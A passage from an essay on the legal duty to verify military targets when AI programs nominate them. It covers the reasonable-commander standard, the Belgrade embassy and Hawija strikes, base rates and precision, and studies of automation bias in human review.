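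Schmitt and Schauss reply that the rule of proportionality already involves this kind of trade-off, and they see no reason to treat the risk of misidentification differently. A sliding threshold can also protect civilians better than a fixed one, because it would forbid attacking the apartment block with the suspected pay office at a level of certainty that would be enough for attacking the isolated shed.

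The comparison with proportionality works only up to a point. That rule concerns harm to people near a military objective, whereas the doubt here is about whether there is a military objective at all. The Protocol has a specific instruction for that doubt, and it favours the civilian. The ICRC's guidance also gives Schmitt and Schauss less support than they suggest. It lists urgency and the harm that could result from a mistake, but doesn't mention the value of the target. (Norway's concern with the consequences of not attacking comes closer to their view.)

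A sliding threshold also raises a practical worry, because the attacker estimates both the value of the target and the probability that it is genuine, and both estimates can err in the same direction. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. According to Just Security, they found that one in five of the strikes killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a legitimate target, but many seem to have died because of flawed or outdated intelligence. A commander who thinks a house is 80% likely to be a command post when the true figure is 50% will make too many mistakes. If the commander also overestimates the command post's value, a sliding threshold will allow even more of them.

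The best standard sets a minimum level of certainty, with a sliding scale above it. "More likely than not" is the lowest minimum that fits the Protocol, because an attacker who thinks a house is probably civilian is clearly in doubt about it. Norway has adopted that standard, and *Deontological Distinction in War* defends much the same one on moral grounds. Some lawyers would accept less certainty in an emergency. Bill Boothby, whom Nasu and Watts quote, thinks a building's dubious character may be enough to justify firing on it during a surprise attack. That may be defensible for soldiers under fire with seconds to decide, but the reasoning does not extend to a commander working through a list of fixed targets.

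On this view, the force could attack the building rated 80% likely to be a command post if the post was directing an assault on a town that evening and few people seemed to live nearby. It could not attack if the post only handled supplies and families might be living upstairs. A targeting program that applied the same cut-off for certainty to every building would treat the two cases alike. So someone has to set the cut-off with the most dangerous mistakes in mind, or consider what each strike would achieve and who would die if the program was wrong.

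## What a reasonable commander must know and ask

Suppose a force bombs a house that its analysts thought was 80% likely to be a command post, and kills a family. Whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what a reasonable commander would have believed and done in the same position. Additional Protocol I does not mention this standard. Courts and investigators developed it, mostly to decide whether someone had committed a crime, and often in cases that had little to do with verifying a target.

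### Where the standard comes from

In late 1944, German forces under General Lothar Rendulic devastated Finnmark, the Norwegian county that borders Russia. Rendulic later told an American military tribunal at Nuremberg that he had honestly believed a Soviet attack was imminent and that scorched earth was the only effective way to slow it. He was wrong about the attack, but in the *Hostage* case in 1948 the judges acquitted him of the Finnmark charge because they had to consider the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". According to the Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors?* (2021), the ruling laid the foundation for the "Rendulic Rule", a key principle of customary law.

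The Rendulic rule fairly protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it offers little support to one who has bombed the wrong building. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) describes the charges of this kind as wanton destruction of property without military necessity, so the case did not depend on whether anyone had checked a target. Rendulic's acquittal over the devastation of Finnmark is also controversial, which weakens it as a precedent. Another tribunal at Nuremberg had convicted his superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts about 500 days earlier, and *The Inclusion of Finnmark’s Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* argues that Rendulic's judges did not consider all the available information.

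The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) required a commander's judgment to be reasonable as well as honest. It tried General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years, over the sniping and shelling of the city's civilians. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges tested proportionality by asking whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

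This test concerns the expected harm from an attack once the commander has established that the target is military. Using it to judge how the commander established that is a further step, but the judgment largely supports it by also requiring reasonable belief about the target's status. Earlier in the judgment, the judges held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, that the person is a combatant. They applied the same test to buildings normally in civilian use.

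The judges did not repeat the phrase "well-informed" when they discussed status. "Information available" to an attacker could mean only what the attacker already had, or also what a phone call would have revealed. The judges were also deciding a criminal charge, so to convict they needed proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, and that the accused had acted at least recklessly. A commander who was merely careless would escape conviction but might still have failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

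The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign for the ICTY prosecutor used the phrase "reasonable military commander" in its report. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injury the same relative value. It suggested using the reasonable commander's values, but accepted that even commanders would disagree in close cases.

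Deferring to soldiers makes some sense for questions of value, because combat experience may help someone judge how much it matters to destroy a bridge. It does not help them tell whether a street map is out of date. The committee was more demanding about the duty to verify facts, which it called "high but not absolute", though it left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use.

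Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the modern standard as what a trained and competent commander, acting reasonably and in good faith, would decide under similar conditions with the information known at the time. The word "known" alone makes this standard too lenient, because under the UK's declaration, information that was "reasonably available" also counts.

### The belief and the search behind it

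Anna, the analyst who confirmed the warehouse nomination from its file alone, may have reasonably believed that the building held rockets. But if a drone was free an hour away, it was unreasonable to stop looking. A commander can also fail by collecting all the available information, including film of families queuing for flour, and ordering the strike regardless.

An investigator should therefore ask whether the commander's belief about the target was reasonable given the information the commander had, which is the main issue in the criminal cases. A separate question, and the one Article 57 mainly addresses, is whether it was reasonable not to gather more information.

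It is well established that what a reasonable commander must know and ask depends on the circumstances at the time, and that commanders have some duty to seek information. It is much less clear how far they must check information that someone else has collected and declared sound. Commanders collect hardly any of their information themselves. Their reliance on other people's work is the closest precedent for relying on an AI program, and investigators of two air strikes treated that reliance very differently.

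### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with several missiles, killing three people and injuring about 15. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which the CIA considered a lawful target because the directorate helped buy military supplies.

According to the ICTY committee's account, American planners had a street address for the directorate and needed coordinates. In mid-April they consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the directorate or accurately showed where the embassy was at the time. An intelligence officer then tried to work out the directorate's position using the land navigation techniques of intersection and resection, but arrived at the embassy's position instead. These techniques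 are suitable for locating distant or inaccessible points, but they give only an approximate location.

Several stages of review then failed to catch the error. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst had entered in the database, which the committee called circular. None of the databases they used to verify targets contained the embassy's correct location, so checking the coordinates against them showed no conflict. Thomas Pickering, a US Under Secretary of State, later admitted that nobody had consulted anyone who might have known what the building was.

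Very late in the process, and largely by luck, one intelligence officer suspected that the coordinates were wrong. The officer tried to raise the concern, but it never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

The committee decided that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought that trying to hold senior leaders criminally responsible was inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It recommended no investigation. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers, and the United States agreed to pay China $28 million, plus $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead.

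This decision offers only limited support to a commander accused of trusting a bad source. The committee was advising on prosecutions, which required intention or recklessness, and it did not find that the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target. It worked only from documents, and NATO had given general answers to its questions about specific incidents. Amnesty International complained that the committee did not explain what difficulties it foresaw in gathering evidence.

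The senior leaders' position is harder to defend than that of the crew, who could hardly have checked a street address from a bomber at night. The committee expected commanders to have an effective intelligence system. Such a system has to evaluate information as well as collect it, and a review that compares a database entry with itself does not evaluate anything.

Crews can also add weak evidence of their own. A week after the embassy strike, NATO aircraft dropped ten bombs on what NATO called a military camp and command post near the village of Koriša in Kosovo. As many as 87 civilians died, mainly refugees. NATO said that intelligence had already validated the target and that the pilot had seen the silhouettes of vehicles in the dark. The silhouettes could not show whether the vehicles belonged to soldiers or refugees. The committee found too little credible information to suggest that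 the crew or their superiors had committed a crime.

In April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came into view just before the bomb struck. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. The committee saw no basis for investigating the first bomb, but its members disagreed about whether the second, dropped after the crew had seen the train, was reckless. They still recommended no investigation.

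### The Dutch strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft in the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, killing at least 70 civilians. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported that the Dutch had approved the strike after receiving advice from an American investigation that civilian casualties were unlikely at night.

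The Sorgdrager Commission, an official Dutch inquiry, published its report in January 2025. According to Just Security, it found that poor American intelligence and the Dutch inability to review it had both played a major role in the strike. The commission also found that the weapons were deployed remotely and the pilot had no say, so the pilot could not make up for these failures. This contradicted a former defence minister, who had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission.

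Just Security also reported that the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted all the commission's recommendations. The ministry has promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike, and to tell parliament at the start of a new operation what intelligence it has access to. In January 2026, Brekelmans visited the region and apologised for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" (Shafaq News, *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*, 2026).

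At Hawija, unlike Belgrade, the building was what the attackers thought it was, a car-bomb factory. The bad advice concerned the civilians around it, so the case is more about estimating harm than verifying a target. But the Dutch still faced a common problem with relying on an outside source, because they were told the answer and could not examine how the Americans had reached it.

The Dutch ministry accepted the commission's criticism and changed its procedures, which is decent evidence that a competent force now thinks it should be able to review the intelligence it relies on. The case does not establish that relying on intelligence one can't review is unlawful, because the commission was not a court and the Dutch government has denied liability.

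The two inquiries can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. The NATO committee was asking whether individuals had committed crimes, and it excused those who had received wrong information from another agency. The Dutch commission asked how a state had come to kill so many people, and it counted the state's inability to check its ally's work as part of the answer. Article 57 binds individuals as well as states, but someone can breach it without committing a crime. A pilot with no means of checking and no warning has a strong defence under it, much stronger than that of a commander who knew there was no proper review and could have arranged one.

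### A program and a trusted analyst

A commander who doubts an analyst's report can ask how the analyst knows, and may learn that it depends on a single informant who has been wrong before. Some programs can also answer questions, now that armed forces have connected language models to their targeting systems. But a fluent answer may not explain why the program nominated a target, and Woodcock and Dorsey warn that these models can present false information with confidence. Analysts bluff too, but a commander who has worked with one for a year has some idea of how to recognize it.

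Woodcock and Dorsey argue that integrated targeting platforms hide many layers of processing behind one screen, so users struggle to question the origin or quality of the data. A commander using such a platform is much like the Dutch before the Hawija strike, who were given a conclusion and had no way to inspect the evidence. But this opacity is a design choice, and a program could instead show the source and date of everything it used. That would make it more open than a secretive ally or an analyst protecting an informant.

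The biggest difference is that a program can repeat a single mistake across many targets, while the officer who misplaced the directorate in Belgrade did so once. Suppose a city has renumbered the houses in one district and a program still uses the old map. If it nominates 40 buildings there by address, it may send aircraft to the wrong building each time, and every file will look consistent.

The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that if precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. That is sensible when the failures are unrelated accidents, but it is a weak defence when 40 wrong addresses share one cause, especially if someone discovered that cause after the third error.

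Repeating the same error also has an advantage, because once the force finds the old map, it can correct all 40 nominations at once. It can also keep retesting a program on buildings whose use it already knows, while few analysts would accept such constant testing. A commander may therefore have better evidence about a program's general reliability than about any analyst's. But the commander is less likely to have a colleague like the one in the Belgrade case, who looked at the target and thought something was wrong. A program raises such doubts only if someone has designed it to, and automation bias makes the people who read its output less likely to raise their own.

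### Questions to answer before acting

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024), a Canadian law professor and former army officer, lists five things a commander must know before relying on AI to make targeting decisions. The first three are how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system distinguishes military targets from civilian ones, and how often the data are updated and how the system weighs new information against old. The other two are how strongly the system favours sparing ambiguous targets, and whether it can avoid lawful targets that the rules of engagement put off limits. West concedes that these two are not strictly necessary for distinguishing civilians from combatants.

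The list is sensible, but it mostly concerns the system and the battlefield. A commander could have good answers to all five and still be looking at a nomination for an embassy. The failures in Belgrade suggest four questions about the particular nomination:

1. Has the force tested this version of the program on targets like this one, in conditions like these?
2. How old are the facts that the nomination depends on?
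3. What evidence for it did not come through the program?
4. If the program were wrong about this target, what would show it, and has anyone looked?

The question about testing matters because a method that is sound for one purpose can be dangerous for another, as the navigation techniques were in Belgrade. A commander doesn't have to read the full test results if the staff can summarize them, for example by explaining that the program did well on barracks in open country but has never been tried in a crowded port.

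The age of a nomination depends on the oldest fact that matters, not the date of the nomination, as with the list of 60 approved targets. West's question about how often the data are updated helps to establish that age, but a database that receives thousands of updates a day can still contain an entry that nobody has updated for years.

A commander can find out whether the review was circular by asking for independent evidence. The Belgrade reviewers could truthfully have reported that the coordinates matched the database, even though their review was circular.

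Staff are most likely to skip the question of what would show the program wrong, because people checking a target naturally look for signs that it is military. Suppose testing has shown that the program sometimes mistakes schools with buses outside for military depots, and it has now nominated a building with buses outside. If the building is a school, children will arrive at about eight in the morning. A drone flying over at midnight will film an empty yard either way, but one flying over at eight would probably settle the matter. In Belgrade, the equivalent check would have been to ask someone who knew the neighbourhood what stood at those coordinates.

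Staff can answer the question about testing once for each version of the program and each type of target. The other three questions need new answers for every nomination. Sometimes nobody will know the answer, but this does not always rule out an attack. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, the commander may have to act on a single recent image, but should know that it is the only one and weigh the doubt accordingly.

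The law clearly requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. These four questions are an argument about what that duty involves when a program has proposed the target, and no treaty or judgment contains them. They have some support in a political declaration on military AI, which the United States drafted and 54 states had endorsed by the time West wrote. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls for "appropriate care" in using these systems and for training that gives users enough understanding of a system's capabilities and limits.

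West goes further and argues that the law itself prohibits commanders from relying on an AI system unless they are confident that doing so upholds distinction, proportionality and precaution. This is persuasive if confidence means having good grounds, but merely feeling confident would be a bad test, since the Belgrade reviewers presumably felt that way.

Dorsey, by contrast, argues that some of a commander's judgement cannot be reduced to numbers, however good the program is. Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive requires moral and legal reasoning about the particular case, and Dorsey thinks statistical outputs can displace this reasoning. Jensen, who believes that either a person or a machine may complete the analysis the law requires, would disagree. Dorsey's argument is stronger for proportionality than for verification, much of which involves establishing facts, such as whether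 there are rockets in the warehouse.

### Whether routine use of AI changes what is reasonable

A standard based on what reasonable commanders do can shift when commanders change their habits. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast, AI-assisted operations will become the baseline for judging which precautions were feasible and which mistakes were reasonable. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in the early phases of recent operations. If such a pace becomes normal, people may consider two minutes a reasonable time for an officer to spend on a nomination and 20 minutes slow.

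Dorsey also fears that commanders who repeatedly follow a program's recommendations will lose the ability to make difficult assessments themselves. The standard compares a commander's conduct with that of a trained and competent commander. If the whole profession gets worse at questioning targets, fewer people's conduct could show that a particular commander should have done better. Agreement between commanders is also weaker evidence that their judgment is sound when they have all looked at the same program's output.

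The "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which the United States and some allies have used in planning strikes, is a partial precedent. If the expected number of civilian deaths was below this value, a strike could go ahead without higher-level approval. Dorsey argues that this encouraged commanders to treat a legal judgement as a matter of staying under a threshold. That is plausible, since people tend to anchor on numbers. But Dorsey presents it as a risk and does not measure how much the value changed decisions, so the argument is only modest evidence that AI will have the same effect.

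The duty to use the technology a force already has points in the opposite direction. West applies it to any decision-support system that improves a force's ability to identify targets, and argues that the law prohibits relying on a system that does worse than the available analysts or commander. On this view, better tools raise the standard a commander must meet. In 1999 it may have taken days to compare every target in a campaign with the current addresses of every embassy, hospital and school. A program with up-to-date lists could do it in minutes, and a commander who had one and didn't run it would struggle to explain why.

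West's argument could lower the standard, however, because it compares the program with the people in the commander's own chain of command. If a force dismisses its best analysts or lets their skills decay, a mediocre program may outperform those who remain. A fairer comparison would be with the analysts the force could feasibly have kept and trained.

AI could easily increase the amount of information that a reasonable commander should have while also making it normal to spend less time questioning it. That change in normal practice could weaken the test of whether a belief was reasonable more easily than the duty to search for information. The test invites comparison with what other commanders would have believed, whereas Article 57 requires everything feasible, not just what is customary. If every officer in a coalition approves nominations within a minute, that may be evidence that they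 had little time, but not that they had no drone to send.

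## What an error rate says about a single nomination

The staff who tested the program that nominated the warehouse might tell the commander that it wrongly marks only 0.5% of civilian buildings as military. The probability that the warehouse is a lawful target also depends on how many buildings in the district are military. With the same test result, that probability could be 79% in one district and 27% in the next, so the commander can't conclude from the error rate alone that it is 99.5%.

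### False-positive rate, precision and base rate

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings and the enemy is using 200 of them for military purposes. The base rate, meaning the share of lawful targets among everything the program examines, is 2%. The program nominates 90% of the military buildings, or 180. It also wrongly nominates 0.5% of the other 9,800, or 49 civilian buildings. The commander receives 229 nominations in total.

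The 0.5% is the false-positive rate, the share of civilian buildings examined that the program wrongly marks. A commander looking at one nomination needs a different figure, precision, which is the share of nominations that are lawful targets. Here it is 180 out of 229, or about 79%. Civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to one, so wrongly marking only 0.5% of them is enough to make more than one nomination in five a civilian building.

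With a false-positive rate of 5%, the program would nominate 490 civilian buildings along with the 180 military ones, and precision would be only 27%.

Legal writing can use "rate of false positives" for either the false-positive rate or the share of nominations that are wrong, and Wolf's article uses it for both. When Wolf compares human analysts with AI, the phrase most naturally means the share of non-targets that a method classifies as targets. When Wolf discusses the choice of features, it means the share of nominations that are mistaken, such as two in ten or one in 100. Wolf's legal argument holds on either meaning, since fewer mistakes are better on both. But a commander who confuses the two could badly misjudge how likely a nomination is to be correct. If one nomination in 100 is mistaken, precision is 99%. If the program instead wrongly marks one civilian building in 100, it nominates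 98 civilian buildings in the northern district, and precision there is 65%.

Overall accuracy is even less useful. The program classifies 9,931 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99.3% accurate. But a program that never nominated anything would be 98% accurate.

### The same program in a district with fewer targets

Now the force moves the program to a southern district, which also has 10,000 buildings but only 20 military ones. The program finds 18 of them and wrongly marks about 50 civilian buildings as military. Precision falls to about 27%, although the software is unchanged. A tenfold rise in the false-positive rate in the north would have lowered precision to the same level. Accuracy rises slightly, to 99.5%, because there are fewer military buildings to miss.

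The calculation is easier with odds. In the north there is one military building for every 49 civilian ones. The program is 180 times as likely to nominate a military building as a civilian one, since 90% divided by 0.5% is 180. Multiplying the two gives odds of 180 to 49 that a nominated building is military. In the south, the starting odds are 1 to 499, so the odds after nomination are 180 to 499. In general,

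odds after nomination = odds before nomination × (share of military buildings found ÷ false-positive rate).

A test of the program can supply the figure in brackets, but the odds before nomination depend on the district and have to come from intelligence, which is often vague. If the staff know only that the enemy is using between 50 and 200 buildings in a district this size, precision could be anywhere from 47% to 79%.

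Precision may also fall during a campaign. As the force destroys military buildings, fewer remain among the thousands that the program examines, while civilian buildings continue to produce false alarms at the same rate. Unless the enemy moves into new buildings, a larger share of the buildings on the fourth week's list will probably be civilian than on the first week's.

A higher base rate makes a nomination more likely to be correct. Suppose analysts use radar tracks of rocket launches to narrow the search to 400 buildings, of which 100 are military. If the program finds 90 of the military buildings and wrongly marks one or two civilian ones, its precision is about 98%. In practice precision would probably be lower, because civilian buildings near a launch site may have more lorries outside, which would make the program more likely to mark them as military. The improvement would still be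 large, so there is good reason to start from independent evidence instead of running the program over a whole population, where a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mark 10,000 out of two million civilians.

### Wrong targets and missed targets

These programs often give each building or person a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for a nomination. In Wolf's example, a force that nominates only people who show every one of a set of proxy features makes one mistake in 100 nominations but misses half the targets. If it also accepts people who show 90% of the features, it finds more targets but nominates more civilians.

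Wolf gives no figures for the looser setting, but figures from the northern district can illustrate its effect. With the strict setting, the program would nominate 100 of the 200 military buildings and about one civilian building. If the looser setting produces the original list of 180 military and 49 civilian buildings, it adds 80 military buildings and 48 civilian ones, so only about 63% of the additional nominations are correct.

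The commander should therefore not apply the average of 79% to every building on the list. It is much too low for the 101 buildings that show every feature and much too high for the other 128. Reviewers can spend most of their time on the weaker nominations only if the program reports which buildings show every feature.

The confidence level that commanders accept may matter more than the time reviewers spend on each name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the first reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If that is right, the people who set the confidence level accepted many of the mistakes before any reviewer saw a name.

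### What human review adds

Review improves the list only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the right ones. Suppose reviewers in the northern district reject 60% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones. About 20 civilian and 171 military buildings remain on the list, and precision rises from 79% to about 90%. If the reviewers reject only 10% of the wrong nominations and the same 5% of the right ones, about 44 civilian buildings remain and precision is still just under 80%.

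| Reviewers reject | Precision in the north (200 military buildings) | Precision in the south (20 military buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.6% | 26.5% |
| 30% of wrong and 30% of right nominations | 78.6% | 26.5% |
| 10% of wrong and 5% of right nominations | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| 60% of wrong and 5% of right nominations | 89.7% | 46.1% |
| 90% of wrong and 5% of right nominations | 97.2% | 77.4% |

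Reviewers who reject 30% of valid and invalid nominations alike do not improve precision. They spare some civilian buildings, but only as striking fewer targets at random would. They still look strict, and a force might cite their rejections as proof that its review is serious.

In the south, reviewers who catch 60% of the mistakes still pass a list on which most buildings are civilian. They would have to catch about 90% to make the list as precise as the program's unreviewed list in the north.

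A second reviewer with the same detection rate would cut the 20 remaining civilian buildings in the north to about eight if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. If both rely on the same old image and miss the same buildings, the second review removes none of the 20.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Kahn and colleagues point out that little research has examined how well military staff detect mistakes by AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from students, members of the public and professionals in unrelated fields.

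In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a drone mission. Participants saw eight images in succession. Each image appeared for 650 milliseconds with a symbol that stood for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

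When the robot's advice contradicted their identifications, 135 people from a university sample reversed 58% of them, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the same situation, 423 online participants reversed 67%, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The participants didn't know that the advice was random, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

A targeting analyst can usually look at an image again, whereas these participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. The online participants also rated the robot better at the task than themselves, and deferring to a better-informed partner is often sensible. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the task to model military procedure. Their experiments are still good evidence that people will defer to a machine whose reliability they cannot judge, even after being reminded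 that mistakes could kill children.

In a much larger experiment with a more military task, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice was attributed to an algorithm, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be worse than none, although these figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

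A later study by Kahn and colleagues suggests that military personnel do this task differently from the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect a difference, which was part of their case for using the general public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When an algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated probability of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

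The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%. That is hardly better than guessing, so many of the civilians had little reason to trust their own judgement. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain it but accept they haven't proved this.

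The cadets' 8.3% counts only those who switched to the wrong answer. It does not count cadets who had made the program's mistake from the start, so it does not imply a detection rate of nearly 92%. The order of events was also unusually favourable, because cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting reviewer normally sees the nomination first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found something similar in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer and fake news. People whose first answer was correct kept it 80% of the time when an AI system wrongly disagreed. But people whose first answer was wrong accepted a correct one from the system only 34% of the time.

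Berger and colleagues recommend an alternative in which a person and the AI system judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. This produced more correct answers in all ten datasets. But when the AI system was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person, who had not seen the AI system's answer, rejected that answer only 47% of the time. The cases the AI system got wrong were often hard for people too. Overall, when the AI system was wrong, the method did about 12 percentage points worse than showing people the AI system's advice. A force worried about killing civilians would do better to drop the tie-breaker and hold fire whenever an analyst who hasn't seen the nomination judges the building to be civilian, though it would miss more lawful targets.

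Studies of people checking finished AI work come closer to what a reviewer does with a nomination. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and 51% of the false positives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Reviewers who caught 51% of the false nominations and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ones would raise precision in the northern district from 79% to about 87%.

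Other studies have found both lower and higher detection rates. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a case study, the human partner detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that a team of AI agents made in three experiments. The agents caught many of the errors themselves, so these figures probably understate how well a person would do as the only reviewer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people caught most of the mistakes made by an AI assistant that helped them review default judgments, which are court rulings usually made when a defendant fails to respond.

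The 60% in the example is therefore possible, but a force shouldn't assume it without testing its own reviewers. The West Point cadets are the closest match to targeting staff, but they were students answering a short survey for a little course credit. Real analysts have more experience, often more time, and colleagues to consult. They may also be exhausted, under orders to produce targets, and reviewing their two-hundredth nomination of the shift. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments couldn't request new information as Ben did, so the results are more relevant to a review like Anna's.

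Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of a program's errors when the program is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong nominations in the north from 49 to about 25, but reviewers relax and their detection rate drops from 60% to 10%. About 22 civilian buildings would then pass review as targets, compared with 20 before the update.

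Accidents have resulted both from relying on automated systems and from rejecting their correct output. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the US Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn also blame the established practice of relying on the automated settings. Telling reviewers simply to trust the machine less would not have prevented the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot it down after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

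### How far to trust a tested rate

In practice, the 0.5% in this example would be an estimate from a test, and even a test with no errors can leave a higher rate plausible. Suppose the force runs the program on 300 civilian buildings and it marks none of them. If the true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the test can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1%, at which precision in the north would be 65%. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free test is three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the force would need to test about 600 civilian buildings without an error.

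The precision measured in a test also depends on the mix of buildings. Testers often want plenty of examples of each kind, so they might use 200 military and 200 civilian buildings. The program would correctly mark 180 of the military buildings and wrongly mark one civilian building, and the testers could report a precision of more than 99%. That figure would be much too high for the northern district, where one building in 50 is military rather than one in two, and even further off in the south.

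Conditions can change the program's own error rates too. In Ukraine, Project Maven's algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. If snow reduced the share of military buildings the program found in the north from 90% to 60% and doubled the false-positive rate to 1%, precision would fall from 79% to 55%.

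Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that advertised success rates may be deceptive because some systems keep learning from new data, which shifts their error rates. Viveros Álvarez also argues that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilians at risk when a system produces targets at an unprecedented rate. The argument about volume is correct for a campaign as a whole. At 1,000 nominations a day, the reported American figure for Iran, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong nominations a day. But volume makes a particular nomination less likely to be right only indirectly, by leaving reviewers less time or by pushing the force to search places with few targets.

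Testers must also know the right answers, which is difficult in war. They can be fairly certain how a building was used on a given day if soldiers walked through it then, but if analysts labelled it from the air, the test measures only whether the program agrees with them. Analysts who treat lorries as a sign of a depot will label a busy furniture warehouse as military, a program trained on their labels will do the same, and the shared mistake will be scored as a success. Records of past strikes are not much more reliable. The coalition that bombed northern Iraq acknowledged far fewer strikes that killed civilians than Khan and Gopal found when they investigated on the ground, so a program tested against its records could have looked much more accurate than it was.

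A program's score can also be mistaken for a probability. The +972 Magazine article describes Lavender's ratings as the likelihood that a person was a militant, and Wolf reads them that way too. But Wolf also suggests that a rating of 100 may have meant only that the person showed all the features. The scores would then rank people by suspicion without giving anyone's chance of being a militant. A score of 80 means an 80% chance only if someone has checked that about 80 of every 100 people or buildings with that score are targets.

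The meaning of a score depends on the base rate, the share of buildings in the area that are military. If buildings that score 80 in the northern district are military 80% of the time, buildings with the same score in the southern district, where the base rate is lower, will be military only about 28% of the time, assuming that the program responds to each kind of building the same way in both districts. To correct this, the program would have to account for the lower base rate, which it can do only if someone supplies a reasonable estimate.

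The most difficult problem for a commander is that mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose 50 of the 229 nominations in the north are for refrigerated buildings. The program confuses cold stores with ammunition depots, so only ten of these 50 are military. Of the other 179 nominations, 170 are right. Precision is therefore 20% for refrigerated buildings and 95% for the rest, and the overall figure of 79% is inaccurate for both groups. If the warehouse has cooling units on its roof, the commander should start from 20%.

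Staff could narrow the group further, to refrigerated buildings near a main road or with military lorries outside. Each narrower group resembles the warehouse more closely, but the force will have tested fewer buildings in it. If it has tested only four refrigerated buildings with lorries outside and the program got three of them right, that 75% is hardly a better guide than the 20%. The commander would then learn more from sending someone to look at the warehouse than from another calculation.

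## Whether reliance on a known error rate can satisfy the duty

Suppose the force now thoroughly checks several hundred nominations from the past month, all of refrigerated buildings in the same district with lorries outside, like the warehouse. It finds that 95% of them are correct, so the commander has a precision figure for buildings of this kind. Is that figure enough to order the strike without sending anyone to look?

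### The argument for relying on the rate

The case for "yes" has four steps:

1. The law does not require an attacker to be certain that a target is lawful.
2. Commanders already act lawfully on fallible sources, such as informants and analysts, whose error rates nobody has measured.
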